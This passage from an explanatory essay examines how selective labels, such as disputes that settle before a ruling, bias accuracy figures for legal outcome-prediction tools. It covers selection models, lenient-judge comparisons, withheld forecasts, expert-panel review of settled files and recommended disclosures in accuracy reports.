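W stands for the recorded features that affect whether a case reaches a ruling, and X for those that affect the ruling. The weights γ and β measure how much each feature matters. The terms u and v represent all unrecorded influences, and the model assumes that they follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. In the roof example, ρ would be negative because the exclusion clauses made insurers fight and also made homeowners less likely to win. With estimates of γ, β and ρ, the analyst can use the model to estimate the chance that the plaintiff would have won each case that settled.

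To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs a factor in W that isn't in X, one that affects settlement but not the ruling. Suppose a court randomly assigns each lawsuit to one of two hearing lists, and 40% of lawsuits on one list reach a ruling compared with 20% on the other. If plaintiffs win the same share of rulings on both lists, there is little sign of selection on the merits. If they win less often on the list with fewer rulings, stronger claims are probably more likely to settle. Without such a factor, the estimate depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption, which nobody can check for the undecided cases.

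Few factors in litigation affect whether a case settles without also affecting how it would be decided. A long wait for trial encourages people to settle, but witnesses also forget what they saw, which can change the ruling. Litigation funding lets a plaintiff hold out for longer, but also lets them afford better experts. A higher trial fee is a better candidate because it gives judges no reason to rule differently, but it might hardly affect settlement in a large lawsuit. The random hearing times in Mexico City come closest, because they affected whether workers attended and could approve a settlement, but they are valid only if attending had no effect on the eventual ruling.

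### Lenient judges and their civil counterparts

Some bail judges release many more defendants than others, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns two judges similar groups of 100 defendants each. The lenient judge releases 90, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 14 fail to return to court. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores from the algorithm, as if the algorithm had jailed them. If nine of the remaining 70 failed to return, the algorithm's failure rate is 9% of the caseload, compared with the strict judge's 14% at the same release rate.

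This method is attractive mainly because every outcome it compares really happened. But the analyst can only test release rates up to the lenient judge's. The calculation also assumes that the algorithm would have jailed the ten defendants whom the lenient judge jailed. If the algorithm would have released some of them, nobody knows how they would have behaved. *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) shows that the data generally don't determine a single failure rate, so any one figure is likely to be biased.

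In the published version of the New York bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimate that using their algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both policies would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so both figures depend on an estimate of what those defendants would have done. According to Rambachan and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues repeated their analysis under different assumptions about how much jailed and released defendants differ in how often they would miss court.

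In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used newer methods and found that 90% of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm when they did so. This fits the earlier evidence that bail judges' private reasons are mostly noise, though that may not be true of an insurer's lawyer who has read the contract.

In civil suits, the closest equivalent of a lenient judge is someone who lets many disputes go on to a ruling. A trial judge who rarely pushes the parties to settle is a poor choice, because the same judge usually makes the ruling. Claims adjusters, the insurance employees who decide what to offer, are more promising if the insurer assigns claims in rotation. But an adjuster may also choose the defence lawyer and gather the evidence. A court-appointed mediator who has no further role in the case avoids that problem.

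Suppose adjusters A and B each receive 100 similar claims and do not influence the rulings. Courts decide 30 of A's claims, and the tool is right in 21. They decide 20 of B's, and the tool is right in 13. Since the claims are similar, the tool's overall accuracy should be about the same for both groups. Counting the undecided claims as all wrong or all right gives a range of 21% to 91% for A's claims and 13% to 93% for B's. Chen and colleagues combine such ranges by taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, which here gives 21% to 91%.

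They also give a condition under which the data yield a single figure: any hidden facts that affect how the two adjusters differ must be unrelated to whether the tool is right. This holds if both adjusters respond to those facts in the same way and A is just less willing to settle, but it fails if A is better at spotting exclusion clauses. Chen and colleagues call this kind of condition a strong assumption that real decision-makers may often violate. With two adjusters, the figure is the difference in correct forecasts divided by the difference in rulings. A's claims produced eight more correct forecasts and ten more rulings than B's, so the estimate is 80%, even though the tool was right in only 70% of A's decided cases and 65% of B's.

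Low rates of rulings are an even bigger obstacle. If a bail judge releases 90% of defendants, the bounds are only 10 points apart. Of the New York injury cases that Helland and colleagues studied, 1.3% ended in a ruling. If an adjuster let five times that share, or 6.5%, reach a ruling, the bounds would still be more than 93 points apart. Some bail researchers extend the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, but doing the same for adjusters would mean extrapolating to 100% from 6.5% instead of from 90%.

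Rambachan and colleagues note that selection often results from several people's choices. For example, a bank offers a loan and the applicant decides whether to accept it. In a lawsuit, the adjuster, the plaintiff and both lawyers can all affect whether the case settles. An adjuster's record therefore depends partly on the plaintiffs' lawyers on the other side, though random assignment should even out this effect over many claims.

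### Withholding some of the forecasts

A vendor could create the missing variation by running the tool on every dispute but withholding the forecast from a random share of them. Suppose it does this with two groups like the 1,000 disputes in the example:

| | Forecast withheld | Forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decided by a court | 380 | 190 |
| Tool correct in decided cases | 291 | about 125 |
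| Accuracy on decided cases | 77% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all disputes | 81% | 81% |

The vendor would see every row except the last. The 11-point difference between the groups is the selection effect of showing the forecast. The withheld group is the right one for checking whether the tool has become less accurate since its release. But the 77% accuracy measured in that group is still 4 points below the tool's accuracy on all disputes, because litigants who don't see the forecast still settle clear disputes for the usual reasons. Withholding the forecast removes only the selection that the tool causes.

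The withheld group has 190 more rulings than the other group, and the tool is right in about 166 of these extra rulings, or 87%. If forecasts sometimes prevent rulings but never cause them, this is how often the tool would have been right in the disputes that settled because of its forecasts. The 87% should not be taken as the tool's overall accuracy, because most of the extra rulings are in clear disputes, which aren't typical, and the condition that Chen and colleagues require does not hold.

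In real lawsuits, part of the difference between the groups could exist because lawyers work harder on cases with good forecasts. Researchers could check this by comparing how much time lawyers spent on similar cases in the two groups.

The vendor would have to keep the withheld forecasts sealed, because a lawyer who knew a forecast but kept it from a client would face a conflict of duty and might act on it anyway. Lawyers who have used a tool for years may also learn to guess its output, and the other side may subscribe to a rival product. Assigning whole law offices to one group or the other would reduce the guessing, but it would not stop the other side from using a rival product.

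Withholding a small number of forecasts isn't enough to measure accuracy precisely. If a vendor withholds 100 forecasts and courts decide 38 of those disputes, a measured accuracy of 77% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing that margin to 4 points takes around 425 rulings, which means withholding about 1,100 forecasts. The vendor would also have to wait for the slow cases to finish, which took years in Mexico City.

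Withholding forecasts to test their accuracy would hurt some customers. A plaintiff who never sees an accurate forecast of a 10% chance of winning may turn down a good offer and end up with nothing. But customers are better off not seeing inaccurate forecasts, and the test is meant to find out how often each happens. Customers should at least consent to the test and pay less if their forecasts are withheld. A vendor could avoid the problem by scoring disputes for a year before selling the tool to anyone. That is cheaper and fairer, but the results become less relevant as the law and the mix of cases change.

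Researchers could add groups to the Mexico City design, showing the forecast to both sides in some disputes and to one side in others. This would test whether a forecast that only one side sees causes trials, as Engstrom and Gelbach expect, or prevents them, as in Gans's model.

Researchers can sometimes find a similar comparison without running an experiment. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 50%. Albright thinks this is partly because judges can blame the recommendation if the defendant is later arrested for a violent crime. An insurance adjuster who overpays could likewise blame the software, so a tool that recommends settling might affect which cases reach court more than a tool that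 only gives a probability.

### Rulings on settled files

The remaining 4 points in the example come from ordinary settlement, and measuring them requires evidence about the settled disputes. One option is to give settled files to retired judges who don't know the forecast or the settlement amount and ask them how they would have ruled. Studdert and Mello's malpractice reviewers similarly checked settled claims for medical errors.

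The best example of this approach is *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, a study of 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. For each of the 1,429 patients whose outcome with continued treatment is unknown, three to five experts read a case summary and estimated the patient's chance of recovery.

Two models had almost the same AUC on the patients with known outcomes, 0.882 and 0.884. On the other patients, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' average estimate by a mean of 41 percentage points, and the second model's by only 5. The AUC on known outcomes alone would not have shown this difference. But the second model's training had pulled it towards the experts' estimates, and its Brier score on the known outcomes was worse, at 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model and 0.25 for a constant forecast of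 50%.

The experts' estimates are opinions and may reflect the same pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment. Retired judges could likewise share lawyers' assumptions about which claims are hopeless. A researcher could test how reliable a panel of judges is by mixing in files from decided cases, with the rulings removed, and checking how often the panel agrees with the court.

Suppose the panel matches the court in 85% of decided files, and the tool matches the panel in 74% of settled ones. If the tool and the panel make unrelated mistakes, the tool's accuracy on settled files, a, satisfies:

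0.74 = 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a)

This gives *a* = 84%. The tool would then be right in about 523 of the 620 undecided disputes. Adding its 291 correct forecasts in decided disputes gives an overall accuracy of 81%. If the panel and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, the 84% is too high.

The calculation also assumes the panel is as reliable on settled files as on decided ones. Rambachan and colleagues make the same assumption about proxy outcomes. The assumption is doubtful for a claim that settled after two letters, because the file may not contain the evidence a court would have heard. The panel's judgments would be easier to compare across the two groups if the decided files included only documents from an equally early stage.

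If three reviewers each spend two hours on a file, reviewing 200 files takes 1,200 hours. The resulting estimate of overall accuracy would have a margin of error of at least 5 points. A language model could read all 620 files for far less money, but it might make the same mistakes as the outcome predictor if it had learned from the same rulings.

Mansouri offers a way to choose which hidden outcomes to look for first. It gives an outcome a higher value if its plausible range is wide and it could change the tool's score a lot, then divides that value by the cost of finding the outcome. Mansouri tested the method on loans with known repayments by hiding some of the outcomes. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about the model's largest errors. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%.

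This rule can be adapted to a legal tool's average squared error. Suppose that outcomes in decided cases match the forecasts, and that the odds in settled cases differ from the forecast odds by no more than a factor of two. Having a panel judge a settled dispute with an 80% forecast is then about twice as useful as having it judge one with a 95% forecast, and 20 times as useful as one with a 51% forecast. At 51%, the squared error is almost the same whoever would have won, so there is little reason to pay a panel. The rule would help less with settled lawsuits than with loans, because Mansouri revealed real repayments and a panel can only give opinions.

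Access to the files may be the hardest part. They contain medical records, legal advice and confidential settlement terms, and a vendor can't share them with a panel unless its customers agree. A large insurer could review its own files, but these would lack any evidence the plaintiff hadn't handed over. The insurer may also not want a written finding that it underpaid hundreds of people with strong claims, particularly if their lawyers could later obtain it. A review would be easier to accept if an independent body removed names and published only totals, but some risk would remain.

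### What an accuracy report should disclose

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* points out that an accuracy figure based only on observed outcomes can make a system look more accurate than it is. A legal vendor can publish enough information for a buyer to judge how serious this problem is, though it can't remove the problem with a better average.

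The report should start by defining the target population, such as "employment claims that customers entered before filing" or "motions to dismiss in federal employment cases". It should also give the share of those disputes that courts decided and the share still open, and list default judgments separately from contested rulings. Readers can calculate the worst-case bounds from these numbers.

The report should then show whether one side, both or neither saw the forecast before each dispute ended. Results for disputes where the vendor withheld the forecast should appear separately. The vendor often won't know whether its client's opponent had a forecast from another company, and those disputes should be listed as unknown, not counted as ones where the opponent had no forecast.

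Finally, it should break down the results by score band, with the number of disputes in each band as well as the number of rulings. For the 1,000 disputes after the tool's release, such a table would look like this:

| Forecast for the likelier side | 95% | 60% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes scored | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Decided by a court | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Tool correct in decided cases | 95% | 60% | 66% |
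| Worst-case bounds for all disputes | 5% to almost 100% | 24% to 84% | 12.5% to 93.5% |

The bands show that the tool is well calibrated on decided cases, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 66%. They also show that courts have tested only 30 of the 600 most confident forecasts, the ones most likely to persuade someone to settle.
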